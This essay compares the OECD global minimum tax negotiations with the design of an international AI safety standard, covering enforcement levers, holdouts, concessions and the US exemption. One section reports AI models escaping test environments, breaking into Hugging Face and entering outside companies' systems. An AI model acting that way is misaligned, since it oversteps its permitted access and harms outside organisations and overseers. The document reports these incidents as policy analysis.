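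Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate the people harmed, and to pay for oversight. They also point out that companies already file tax returns and governments already have auditors, which makes a tax practical. A tax on the electricity or water that data centres use is easier to calculate than one based on the danger AI poses, because utilities already measure electricity and water use. It is harder to tell how much of that use is for AI. Companies can also move their computing abroad to avoid a tax.

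They present taxation as a complement to other rules. That seems right for safety, where the third purpose is the most useful. With even a small part of €130 million a year, the AI Office could hire many more evaluators. But a levy that raises money only when developers skip tests is a bad way to fund a regulator, because the money would disappear if the levy worked. A finance ministry that relied on the money might then prefer that some developers keep skipping tests.

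### Models that never reach a customer

A sales ban does not directly affect a model that its developer uses only internally, for example to write software or help train its successor. Such a model can still cause harm outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post.

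Soares reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents, and that a Google model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an earlier escape in May. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

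It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches.

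A clearer law could make a company's right to sell any of its products depend on how it handles its unreleased models. The company would then still have €150 million at stake in the 30% coalition, even if the dangerous model earned nothing. Certification could cover internal models too, because the host country's regulator would supervise development as well as sales.

Foreign governments have more difficulty enforcing safety rules on military models. The AI Act excludes systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found similar exclusions across the jurisdictions they studied. Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They argue that civilian rules are more achievable and that private companies did most frontier development in 2023. But a state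 laboratory can train the same dangerous model, and restricting market access would not affect it because it has no foreign customers. Of these measures, only controls on chips and cloud computing could slow it down, and they would not stop a government with its own chips.

### Published models and services from abroad

Some developers publish their model weights so that anyone can download and run the model. A regulator can order a website to remove the files, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already made. The threat of losing revenue in the coalition may also fail to deter these developers, because they may earn nothing there from a model they give away.

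Publishing a model also makes the developer's safeguards less reliable. Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that someone can remove them in minutes with a few dozen training examples. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of which were altered versions of others. No single country can contain the spread of these models, so testing has to happen before publication. Responsibility for testing therefore falls largely to the developer's host country, or to whoever controls the chips and data centres used for training.

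Gomes argues that restricting published models may even make matters worse by pushing people towards unsupervised computers and smuggled chips. He would rather build safeguards into the hardware. His argument is persuasive for ordinary models, which help countries that could never afford to train their own. It is weaker for a model that can help make a biological weapon, because a restriction reduces the number of people who might use it, even if it stops only some of them.

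Services that run on foreign computers pose a milder version of the same problem. A regulator can block a website and punish a local reseller, but a determined user can get around both. A criminal outside the coalition can also use an excluded model to attack people inside it, even if no one sells the model there. In that case, the ban costs the developer money but doesn't protect the coalition from the attack.

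### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate between one another's products or favour their own. The rules make exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not disguised trade protection, and for action that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues conclude that import and export controls on AI are, at first sight, compatible with these rules, but note that lawyers still debate whether trade law applies to AI at all.

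WTO judges may apply a necessity test, asking how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. A ban on a model whose developer refuses all testing would probably do well on this test, because the goal is to save lives, the ban keeps the untested model out, and the developer has blocked the obvious alternative, testing. A ban would be harder to defend if the developer had offered the importing country full access to the model.

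A ban on cars designed with uncertified AI looks much more doubtful under trade law. The finished car may be safe, so the ban would protect people only indirectly, by pressuring another government. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "arguably" cover how a company makes a product. Their case is stronger if many countries have agreed on the standard, because trade law gives weight to international standards.

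The coalition would also have to treat its own developers the same way, because a levy that only foreign companies paid would look like a tariff. Even a government that won at the WTO might face retaliation from a powerful host country.

### Who is paid for enforcing?

The top-up tax pays whichever country collects it. The AI measures offer much weaker rewards.

| Measure | Effect on the enforcing country | Benefit to a host that enforces the rule itself |
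|---|---|---|
| Top-up tax | Collects the tax | Collects the tax first |
| Market-access condition | May collect fines; may lose the product | Its developers keep foreign customers |
| Certification | Loses some trade | Its companies keep that trade |
| Duty on parent companies | Pays for supervision; companies may leave | Little |
| Chip conditions | Loses chip sales | Can import chips |
| Duties on cloud companies | Its cloud companies may lose customers | Little |
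| Levy | Collects money while developers skip tests | Could collect the levy first |

Among the AI measures, only fines and the levy raise money for the enforcing country, and both stop doing so once developers run their tests. Otherwise, enforcement mostly costs the country something, and it shares the benefit, a lower risk of disaster, with countries that did nothing. In the earlier example, where ten countries share a harm of 40, a country that prevented all of it would gain only 4. If enforcing the rule cost it 5, it would have no reason to do so alone, even though the ten countries together would gain 35 after that cost.

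Keeping foreign customers or importing chips can matter more to a host country than tax revenue, but only if the country needs those customers or chips. Argentina would probably have to import the chips for its planned data centres, so a chip agreement could make its promise of no AI rules harder to keep. The United States has a large market of its own and designs the chips, so it has much less to gain from complying.

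## How reluctant countries were brought in, and who stayed out

In mid-2021 no country had passed a top-up tax, so a low-tax government would lose revenue to others only if a deal went through. Supporters of the minimum tax first had to persuade countries to sign, and they won several over by softening the terms.

### From 21% to 15%

The Biden administration planned to tax the foreign earnings of American companies at 21%. It had an interest in a similar minimum elsewhere, since those companies would otherwise pay more tax than their foreign rivals. But some governments considered 21% too high, according to *Biden Administration proposes global minimum tax for corporations of at least 15%* (Mohsin and Davison, 2021). On 20 May 2021 the Treasury proposed a global rate of at least 15%, which it described as a floor that negotiators should try to raise (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *READOUT*,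 2021).

The countries never raised the minimum rate above 15%. A 21% minimum would have increased the top-up tax from €9.7 million to €15.5 million for the group in the earlier example, which had an effective tax rate of 5% and €97 million of profit subject to top-up.

On 1 July, 130 of the Inclusive Framework's 139 members accepted an outline. EY's *OECD announces conceptual agreement in BEPS 2.0 project* (2021) lists the nine that did not: the EU members Ireland, Hungary and Estonia, along with Barbados, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and Sri Lanka. The three EU members mattered most at this point because EU tax laws require the consent of every member state.

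### What Ireland, Estonia and Hungary got

Ireland objected to the words "at least" in the proposed minimum of "at least 15%", because the rate could later become 18% or 20% and Ireland wanted to promise investors a stable one. In October, the Government of Ireland announced in *Ireland joins OECD International Tax agreement* that the country had "secured the removal of 'at least'" and would keep its 12.5% rate for more than 160,000 businesses with revenue below €750 million. Finance minister Donohoe recalled in *Speech by Minister Donohoe at European Movement Ireland (EMI) seminar* that the European Commission had assured him the EU directive would not go beyond the international agreement.

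Ireland's bargaining position was weak, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax*, because it could not realistically stay outside a deal that everyone else had joined. But the Biden administration wanted Ireland in because many American companies had their international headquarters there. BreakingNews.ie's *Two corporate tax rates possible under OECD deal* pointed out that the remaining holdouts could not block the agreement, and that other countries could tax the profits multinationals booked in Ireland.

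The minimum tax was a problem for Estonia because the country taxes a company's profit only when the company pays it out to shareholders, so a subsidiary that reinvests everything can have an effective rate of zero. Estonia asked for the longest possible delay before a top-up tax would fall due and got four years, according to ERR News' *Estonia joins global corporate tax reform*. Prime Minister Kaja Kallas said that taxation of large multinationals would change whatever Estonia decided. According to The Baltic Times' *Minimum tax won't lead to massive exodus of large companies from Estonia*, the finance ministry thought Estonian businesses could be worse off outside the agreement than inside it.

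Hungary had called the minimum tax a violation of its financial sovereignty. In early October its foreign minister met the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, who told him the agreement was very important to the United States. Hungary signed days later. It kept its 9% corporate tax rate, and its government took credit for the substance exclusion and a ten-year transition, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary’s Pathway to Joining the Global Minimum Tax Agreement*.

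A comparison of the July and October versions of the OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) shows that the transition applies to every country. DW's *World leaders hail agreement on global corporate tax rate* mistakenly described it as a special rate for Hungary.

| Term | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rate | At least 15% | 15% |
| Profit taxed only when paid out | No top-up if paid out within 3 to 4 years and taxed at the minimum | 4 years |
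| Substance exclusion during the transition | At least 7.5% of payroll and tangible assets, for 5 years | 10% of payroll and 8% of tangible assets at first, falling to 5% over 10 years |
| Groups new to foreign markets | To be explored | Exempt from the backstop for 5 years |

The longer transition helps factories far more than it helps companies that shift profit on paper. A manufacturer in Hungary with a profit of €100 million, an effective rate of 9%, a payroll of €200 million and tangible assets of €400 million would owe a long-run top-up of 6% of €70 million, or €4.2 million. With the higher percentages at the start, it would owe 6% of €48 million, or about €2.9 million. For the low-taxed subsidiary in the earlier example, the same change only reduces the top-up from €9.7 million to €9.5 million. Negotiators could therefore give Hungary the longer transition it wanted without helping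 tax havens much.

Ireland's concession cost more in the long run, because it removed the only words in the text that pointed towards a higher rate.

### Why four countries refused

Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not sign in October. Pakistan had accepted the July outline and then withdrew, according to Tax Journal's *The two pillar framework*. Except in Sri Lanka, the recorded objections were mostly to Pillar One, the other half of the deal, which required countries to give up their digital services taxes.

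Nigeria's finance minister gave the most detailed reasons for staying out. Ahmed (2021), in *Statement by Mrs. (Dr.) Zainab Shamsuna Ahmed*, complained that Pillar One covered only about 100 companies, fewer than half of them of interest to Nigeria. Nigeria would get a share of a company's profit only if that company had at least €1 million in sales there. It would also have to accept binding international arbitration, although its constitution gives tax disputes to a federal court. Ahmed expected Nigeria to lose more revenue than it gained, and said negotiators had ignored most of its concerns.

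Kenya had similar worries about its digital tax and about arbitration. A Kenyan tax commissioner said a country must know exactly what it will get in return before giving up revenue it already has, according to Reuters' *Kenya spurns global tax deal saying numbers need interrogation*. That caution looks sensible now, since Pillar One has never taken effect.

Pakistan's finance minister said that Pillar One had "nothing for developing countries", according to South Centre (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The OECD estimated that the whole deal could bring Pakistan up to $150 million a year, The News International reported in *Pakistan to get Rs26 bn extra tax annually, says OECD*.

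Sri Lanka objected to the minimum tax itself. Its treasury secretary told the Daily Mirror that signing would stop the government from offering tax concessions to foreign investors, for example in the Colombo Port City development. As of mid-2026 Sri Lanka had neither signed nor introduced a domestic top-up tax, but staying out may not protect those concessions. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) warns that multinationals there may still owe top-up tax to other countries.

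Kenya and Nigeria also alleged that powerful countries had threatened others with trade sanctions to make them sign, according to Nation's *Kenya adamant about rejecting global tax regime, cites arm-twisting*. Both governments were defending their own refusal, so the claim needs better evidence. By spring 2023, both seemed less opposed to the deal. Kenya announced plans to align its digital tax with it, and Nigerian officials held a workshop on the minimum tax with the OECD (Tax Journal's *International review for May*).

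Combining the two pillars in one package offered something to countries with many customers and few multinational headquarters, but it also lost signatures for the minimum tax from governments whose main objection was to Pillar One. A minimum AI safety standard tied to trade or chip agreements could likewise lose members that object mainly to those agreements.

### Two vetoes in Brussels

A country that could not block the agreement at the OECD could still block the EU directive. Poland did so in spring 2022, as BDO's *Agreement reached to postpone Estonia’s implementation of the global minimum tax* reports. Poland wanted a guarantee that Pillar One would also come into force. It dropped its objection by June, though its reasons for doing so are less clear than Hungary's.

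Hungary then said at the June meeting of finance ministers that it could not support the directive. It argued that the tax would raise companies' tax bills, make Hungary less competitive and lead to job losses, according to Andersen's *Hungary has given in*. Eight months earlier, it had signed the agreement that the directive was meant to carry out.

Hungary dropped its opposition to the directive in December, on the understanding that its local business tax would count towards the 15% minimum, according to the law firm CMS. A company with €100 million of profit might pay €9 million in corporate tax and €4 million in local business tax. It would owe up to €6 million more if only the corporate tax counted, but at most €2 million more if both did. EU governments settled the directive in the same talks as aid for Ukraine and Hungary's frozen EU funds, so the tax concession was probably not the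 only reason Hungary agreed.

Hungary thus won concessions twice, first for its signature and then for its vote. Requiring unanimity encourages this, because the last government to agree can ask for the most. An AI agreement that takes effect among willing countries would give a single holdout much less bargaining power. But the unanimous directive also obliged governments to legislate, which the OECD agreement could not do.

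### From signature to law

Signing in October 2021 did not oblige a country to pass the tax into law, and most signatories have not done so. Koch and colleagues found data for 218 tax systems in 2026. Thirty-three had all three of the tax's rules, 30 had some and 155 had none.

| Group | Domestic top-up tax | Parent-country rule | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 218 tax systems | 62 | 47 | 33 |
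| 145 Inclusive Framework members | 60 | 46 | 32 |
| 38 OECD countries | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| 22 tax havens | 14 | 11 | 5 |

The 155 include many small territories where few large multinationals do business, so the count overstates the gap. Still, adoption is very uneven across regions. Twenty-six of the 33 tax systems with the backstop are in Europe. Africa, South America and North America each have one country with the parent-country rule. Of the 26 OECD countries with all three rules, 18 are EU members.

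China and India have taken no substantive steps towards the tax, and Koch and colleagues do not explain why. India agreed to it at the last moment and China signed reluctantly, according to The News International's *Biggest corporate sector tax deal by OECD*. Both set ordinary corporate tax rates well above 15%, so a domestic top-up might bring them little. But without a parent-country rule, they leave other countries to collect any top-up on Chinese and Indian companies' profits in tax havens. The United States also has none of the three rules, though its reasons have more to do with its power to negotiate an exemption.

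Estonia's case shows the risk of offering concessions in exchange for signatures. *Estonia May Not Pass Domestic Minimum Tax, Official Says* (Buell, 2021) reported that, less than two weeks after signing, Estonia was not "enthusiastic" about the tax and was unsure whether to legislate. The EU directive lets a member state postpone the parent-country rule and the backstop if fewer than 12 multinational groups have their parent company there. Estonia, which has two or three such groups, took the option. By 2026 it had still not enacted the tax, although it had obtained a four-year clause for its companies.

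An AI agreement could guard against this by taking effect only after named countries had passed the necessary laws. Pillar One's treaty has such a condition. It needs ratification by a "critical mass" of countries and has not yet taken effect. The minimum tax had no such condition and began with the countries that were ready. That approach seems better for AI safety, provided the first group includes enough of the countries where developers work.

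### Complaints about who wrote the rules

Developing countries had warned early that they might not support the deal for long. In September 2021 the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates on financial matters, argued that the deal would "not be sustainable even in the medium run" unless developing countries got fairer shares (Connolly, 2021, *G-24 warns that global tax deal will fail without better terms*).

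One of the G-24's demands was that the subject-to-tax rule, another part of Pillar Two, cover more kinds of payment. Tax treaties often limit what a country may charge on interest and royalties that a local company pays abroad. The rule would let a developing country ask its treaty partner for permission to tax such payments, up to a total rate of 9%, when they go to a related company taxed at less than that. The local software company in an earlier example paid €80 million for patents and a brand, and 9% of that would be €7.2 million.

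Complexity was another complaint. A tax authority with a handful of international specialists has to apply the model rules and their long commentary to companies with far more tax advisers than it has staff. South Centre also criticised Pillar One as hard to administer and likely to bring developing countries little revenue or even a loss.

Dean, Ryu and Lopez-Flores (2025), in *Back to the Future*, argue that the OECD has favoured rich countries for decades and that the minimum tax mostly lets those countries tax profits that belong to poorer ones. The domestic top-up tax weakens this objection because it lets low-tax countries collect the top-up before other countries can. But a government benefits from this only if it can write and run the tax.

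South Centre's *OECD Two Pillar Solution Designed to Prevent the Offshoring of High Tech* (2026) goes further and says the minimum tax was meant from the start to bring production back to rich countries. This claim is hard to reconcile with the tax's exemption for payroll and factories, or with Germany's stated motives in 2019, which concerned digital levies and tariffs.

Many of these governments now want the United Nations to set tax rules instead. A draft UN convention would tax multinationals where they do business. It could help countries collect $394 billion more a year, according to Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026), a press release from a campaign group. The EU and the UK, which stand to gain the most by that estimate, oppose the text, and the United States has left the talks. Dean and colleagues accept that the OECD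 works faster than the UN, where consensus among so many members is slow, so they suggest that the UN set the direction and the OECD draft the details.

Countries negotiating an AI safety floor would face the same choice between moving quickly and giving everyone a fair hearing. Countries without frontier developers have no models to regulate, but an AI-enabled attack or epidemic could harm them as badly as anyone. If they see the text only after the United States, China and the EU have finished it, they may refuse to join, as Nigeria did with Pillar One.

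### Which countries does a safety floor need?

Almost any country can undermine a tax agreement, because a company can book billions in profit on a small island where it has a few employees.

Frontier developers need large clusters of chips, and about 90% of that computing power is in the United States and China. A safety floor agreed between just those two would cover nearly all frontier developers, far more than one signed by a hundred other countries. The next most useful members are places that are essential to the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and large markets such as the EU.

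This could change within a few years. If the cost of training a model with a given set of dangerous capabilities halved every year, it would fall from $1 billion today to about $31 million in five years, and dozens of countries could host a developer of such a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run and alter the model even in a small country with no developers of its own.

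The order of recruitment should probably be the reverse of the one used for the tax. The Inclusive Framework signed up 136 members and then waited to see which would legislate. A minimum AI safety standard could start with the few countries that now host frontier AI development, then bring in others before they can train dangerous models.

### What could AI negotiators offer?

The concessions that persuaded countries to sign the tax deal in 2021 would be risky for AI. Ireland got a minimum rate that would not rise, but a minimum safety standard has to rise if models become more dangerous. Estonia got four years for its companies to pay out their profits, and Hungary got a ten-year transition. AI could change a great deal during delays that long, as it has in the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared.

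The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group at a Californian non-profit that fears human extinction from AI, has proposed a treaty with other rewards for joining. The treaty would halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), a much more demanding commitment than a safety floor. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs, because monitoring is expensive and a small country may not have an intelligence service capable of it.

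Countries outside the treaty could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. To stop developers from moving their staff to a non-member, members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere. If a country came close to building superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. These last measures would also apply to members. A country that left the treaty would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters.

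The threats are plausible against a country that has to import its chips. But they depend on the United States and China having already joined, and the proposal offers little to persuade those two beyond the danger itself. Its historical examples are also mixed. Sanctions made North Korea poorer but didn't stop it from building nuclear weapons.

Some of the rewards would suit a safety floor better than the threats would:

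- **Access to models** is worth little if a country can buy the same models without joining. To make it an inducement, developers would have to withhold products from non-members and lose the sales. Early access for a member's testers would cost them less.
- **Computing power** is attractive to countries that cannot afford their own, but it could help them train dangerous models. The coalition would have to keep the data centres on its members' territory and supervise their use.
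- **Money for testing** carries the least risk. Suppose 20 countries each built an evaluation unit as large as the European AI Office's, with 36 staff at an assumed cost of €150,000 per person. The total would be €108 million a year, less than the €130 million that one developer spends on compliance in the earlier example.

None of these rewards matches the top-up tax, which lets a country that joins collect money from the companies themselves. The rewards would need funding every year, and a new government in a donor country could cancel it.

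### Could middle powers start without the largest?

The minimum tax is somewhat encouraging for middle powers, meaning countries with sizeable markets or important technology but no control over the leading AI developers. Most of the countries that apply the tax in full are European, and low-tax countries changed their laws even though the United States, China and India did not. If European governments had waited for all three, there would probably be no minimum tax.

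The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and others could agree on one set of tests and accept each other's results. Developers would then face one set of requirements instead of several, and each government would need fewer evaluators. These countries are also home to makers of the lithography machines and memory that every advanced AI chip depends on. If the US or China later became more willing to accept minimum standards, perhaps after a serious accident, a tested set of rules would be ready.

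Such a group is vulnerable because it has to hold together against governments with more to offer. In the earlier example, a coalition needed at least 26% of a developer's profit to make compliance worthwhile. Five equal members with 30% between them would meet that condition, but if one left, the other four would have only 24% and the developer could ignore them. The backstop is more stable because if one country repeals it, the others collect a larger share.

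A host government that disliked the coalition's rules would therefore need to sway only one of the five members. It could offer that member cheaper chips or threaten tariffs on its car exports.

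## The exemption for American multinationals

The United States campaigned for the global minimum tax in 2021, but in 2025 Congress considered a tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. Under this pressure, America's closest allies agreed to exempt American multinationals before the bill became law.

### From advocate to opponent

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called the October 2021 agreement a "once-in-a-generation accomplishment for economic diplomacy" (*Statement by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen on the OECD*, 2021), but only Congress could change American tax law to match it.

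Congress had already passed a minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits in 2017. Its rate was lower than the new global minimum, and it averaged a company's foreign taxes across all countries. A month before the deal, the U.S. Treasury (2021) urged Congress to raise the rate to at least 21%. That November the House passed a bill that would have calculated the tax separately for each country, but the reform stalled in the Senate. In 2022 Congress passed a 15% minimum tax on the accounting profits of the largest companies, but that tax does not follow the common rules. Yellen was still asking Congress to act in March 2024, according to The National's *Janet Yellen pushes US Congress to support global minimum tax deal* (2024).

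President Trump disowned the deal on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), which many accounts call an executive order, he declared that the previous administration's commitments had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress adopted them. Congress had never adopted them, so the memorandum changed little.

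In the memorandum's other, more important instruction, Trump gave his treasury secretary 60 days to find foreign tax rules that were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies, and to propose responses.

### The retaliatory tax

Republicans in Congress responded in that year's main budget bill. Section 899 would have raised American taxes on people, companies and government bodies from countries whose taxes the bill treated as unfair. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes in H.R. 1* (2025), the main targets were the backstop rule and digital services taxes, which are levies on the revenue of online businesses. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025.

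The House version would raise the tax rate by five percentage points in the first year and by five more each year after that, up to a total of 20, according to Plante Moran's *Section 899 proposed legislation to increase US tax rates* (2025). For an investor from a targeted country who received $10 million a year in American dividends, taxed at 30%, the tax would rise from $3 million to $3.5 million in the first year and $5 million in the fourth.

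Section 899 resembled the backstop, the rule it was meant to retaliate against. The backstop charges a company because a sister company abroad paid too little tax, and Section 899 would have charged an investor because of a law the investor's government had passed.

Section 899 never took effect. On 26 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Congress to remove it because he had reached an understanding with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, according to Withum's *House Bill's Proposed Section 899* (2025). Two days later, the G7 (2025) announced that groups with an American parent should be fully exempt from the parent-country rule and the backstop, on both domestic and foreign profits. The G7 called removing Section 899 "crucial" to the understanding.

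The other six members kept their domestic top-up taxes and got a promise that the countries would deal with any substantial new profit shifting or unfair competition. The OECD's secretary-general welcomed the statement as a "breakthrough" (OECD, 2025).

### Twenty-eight objections and an eight-day veto

The G7 could not change the minimum tax alone, because the Inclusive Framework decides by consensus. Twenty-eight countries sent the OECD written concerns about the exemption in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD's 'Side-by-Side' Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries* (2025). They included Britain, France, Germany and Italy, which had accepted the G7 understanding only weeks before but now asked the United States for more economic evidence.

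China called any approach that singled out one country "a violation of the principle of fair competition" and wanted equal treatment in similar circumstances. Finland doubted that its companies would compete on equal terms with American ones. New Zealand argued that every country has the right to decide how to tax its own residents. Brazil and India also considered the exemption unfair and a limit on their right to tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Countries Rework Minimum Tax to Appease US as Concerns Mount*.

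Estonia objected to a more technical proposal from American officials, which would have affected a lot of money. It would have let countries subtract the American tax on a subsidiary's profit when calculating their own domestic top-up. In the earlier example, the low-tax country would have collected €3.7 million instead of €9.7 million if the United States had already charged €6 million on the same profit. Estonia argued that some governments would face pressure to adopt the rule even if it were optional. The final package left it out.

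In December the OECD put the package to a silent procedure, in which a text passes unless a member objects. Estonia blocked it on 10 December (Pinner, 2025, *Estonia Blocks OECD Adopting US' Global Min. Tax Exemption*). Its finance ministry argued that the minimum tax was too complex and would bring too little revenue to countries with few multinational headquarters (Danes, 2025, *Estonia withholds support for OECD Pillar Two “side-by-side” package*).

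Estonia wanted the same treatment as the United States. Malta, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Czechia and China reportedly objected too (Parker, 2025, *Tax News & Views International Weekly*). Poland had also protested but had gone back to supporting the deal. Most of these countries had so few large multinational groups that they could already postpone the rules, but they wanted a guarantee that they would never have to apply them.

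Parker also reported that Republicans in Congress had promised to bring back Section 899 if American companies faced the new taxes when a temporary protection expired at the end of the year. On 18 December, Estonia and Czechia dropped their opposition, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Estonia, Czechia Drop Opposition to Revised Minimum Tax Deal* (2025). Estonia's veto had lasted eight days, whereas Hungary had held up the EU directive for six months in 2022 and won a concession on its local business tax. Blocking the package would have exposed every country that taxed American groups, including Estonia's allies, to retaliation.

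The Inclusive Framework adopted the package on 5 January 2026. Bessent called it a "historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

### What American groups still owe

The side-by-side exemption means that a group with an American parent owes no top-up tax under the parent-country rule or the backstop, wherever it operates. Domestic top-up taxes still apply. The table shows who collects the €9.7 million in the example if the group's parent is French and if it is American.

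| Low-tax country | French parent | American parent |
|---|---|---|
| Has a domestic top-up tax | Low-tax country collects €9.7m | Low-tax country collects €9.7m |
| Has none | France collects €9.7m | No country collects it; American tax on foreign profit may apply |

A low-tax country cannot attract American groups by exempting only them from its domestic top-up tax. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that with such an exemption, the tax would lose its qualified status. Other countries would then no longer have to accept it in place of their own, so the country could lose revenue from the European and Asian groups operating there.

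Foreign groups can't get the exemption by putting an American holding company between the top parent and its subsidiaries, because only the top parent's location counts. But a group could move its top parent to the United States, and Mayer Brown says some may.

American groups must still file an information return, partly because they claim the exemption on that form. The full rules also apply to them for 2024 and 2025. Countries have to write the exemption into their own law, backdated to January 2026 if necessary. Some constitutions may not allow backdating, so a few American groups could still face the backstop for a time.

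### The tests for an exemption

The package sets conditions that any country can try to meet and does not name the United States as a special case. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) gives the conditions in full.

At home, the country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, including regional taxes. General deductions lower the rate that counts, so a 20% tax that lets companies deduct a quarter of their income counts as 15%, and the country fails. It also needs either a domestic top-up tax or a minimum tax of at least 15% on accounting profit, covering a substantial part of the income of large groups. There must also be no "material risk" that its groups will pay less than 15% on their domestic profits overall.

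The country must also tax its companies' foreign profits, even when the subsidiaries keep the money abroad. It may exempt some highly taxed income, such as oil and gas income, but not royalties, which are easy to move. It needs substantial rules against profit shifting, and again there must be no material risk of an overall rate below 15%. It must also give its companies credit for the domestic top-up taxes they pay abroad.

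A country that meets only the domestic conditions can get a narrower exemption, which protects its groups' profits at home from the backstop.

In January 2026 the United States was the only country on the list for the full exemption, according to EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026). Other countries with suitable laws already in force could ask for an assessment by mid-2026, and the rest can apply in 2027 or 2028. China's corporate tax rate is 25%, but it has no domestic top-up tax, so it would probably have to pass new laws to qualify.

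The American rules do not seem to fit the last condition on foreign profit well. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026) puts the American rate on that profit at 12.6% to 14%. Milin and Georges say the negotiators designed the criteria to match existing American law.

Worldwide averaging widens the gap between the two systems. Milin and Georges imagine a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. If both systems had a 15% rate and no exclusions, the company would owe another $10 under the American system and $15 under the minimum tax.

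### A rescue or a privilege?

Supporters say the package saved the tax. The European Commission says in *Commission welcomes OECD agreement on a global minimum tax package* that it stabilises the system and preserves minimum taxation. Without a deal, European governments would have had to choose between repealing their rules and risking a trade war. Even Milin and Georges, who would have preferred Congress to meet the common standard, consider the deal better than either of those options. According to the International Bar Association, Trump had dropped the threat to retaliate by September 2026.

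Objectors believe the United States got an exemption because it could hurt other countries. Estonia asked for the same treatment on the grounds that it lacks large groups, a reason unrelated to power, but did not get it. The tests are formally open to every country, but one whose laws don't already resemble those of the United States would have to change them to qualify.

Both readings are partly right. Supporters can point out that some havens now impose their own 15% tax on American groups, and that the package leaves those taxes in place. But the exemption also puts less pressure on the remaining havens to adopt a top-up tax, so the damage it does may grow over time.

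The Inclusive Framework has promised to examine the exemption's effects by 2029 and to act on any substantial problem. It will look, for instance, for groups that move their parent company and for profits that build up in havens without a top-up tax. But if it needs consensus to act, the United States can block any change to its own exemption.

The exemption restricts American policy a little. Milin and Georges point out that the United States could lose the exemption by cutting its corporate rate below 20%, repealing the 15% minimum tax on accounting profits or lowering its tax on foreign profits. A listed country must report any such change within three months. A president who wants further tax cuts for companies now has to consider whether they would expose those companies to foreign top-up taxes.

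### Does stopping one kind of competition make another worse?

So far the argument has rested on the assumption that a stronger minimum tax would be better. Kern (2025), an American law professor, questions this in the working paper *The Hole in the Global Minimum Tax*. Kern distinguishes competition for reported profit, which companies can move on paper, from competition for real investment such as factories.

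Profit shifting reduces the pressure on countries to compete for investment by cutting their tax rates. Suppose a factory in a country with a 30% tax rate makes a profit of €100 million, and its owner can shift €80 million to a haven with no tax. The owner pays €6 million in tax on the remaining €20 million. Moving the factory to a country with a 15% rate and shifting the same amount would save the owner only €3 million. If a minimum tax stopped all shifting, the owner would pay €30 million in the first country and €15 million in the second. Moving would then save €15 million, so the first country would be under much more pressure to cut its rate.

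Whether the minimum tax does more good than harm then depends on how much profit it covers and how much profit would stay in a country whatever the tax rate. The first amount determines how much governments gain when companies stop shifting profit. The second matters because a government that cuts its rate to keep a factory also loses revenue from businesses that would have stayed anyway. Kern finds suggestive evidence that the second amount is larger, in which case the tax could do substantial harm.

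Kern would prefer to extend the tax to more profit. If that isn't possible, the paper supports a lower rate or averaging across countries, the features of the American system that Milin and Georges criticise. This argument doesn't justify exempting one country's companies, because their competitors still face the stricter rules. The evidence is also preliminary, and other scholars expect the minimum tax to reduce profit shifting without making competition for investment worse.

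An AI safety floor could have a similar side effect. At present, a developer might easily avoid a rule, for example by releasing a model through a foreign subsidiary. If governments closed such routes, moving research abroad would become the main way to escape the rules, and countries without rules would have more to gain by attracting whole laboratories. That would still be a smaller problem than leaving the easy routes open, because moving a laboratory is much harder than changing a contract.

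### The main host is the hardest country to pressure

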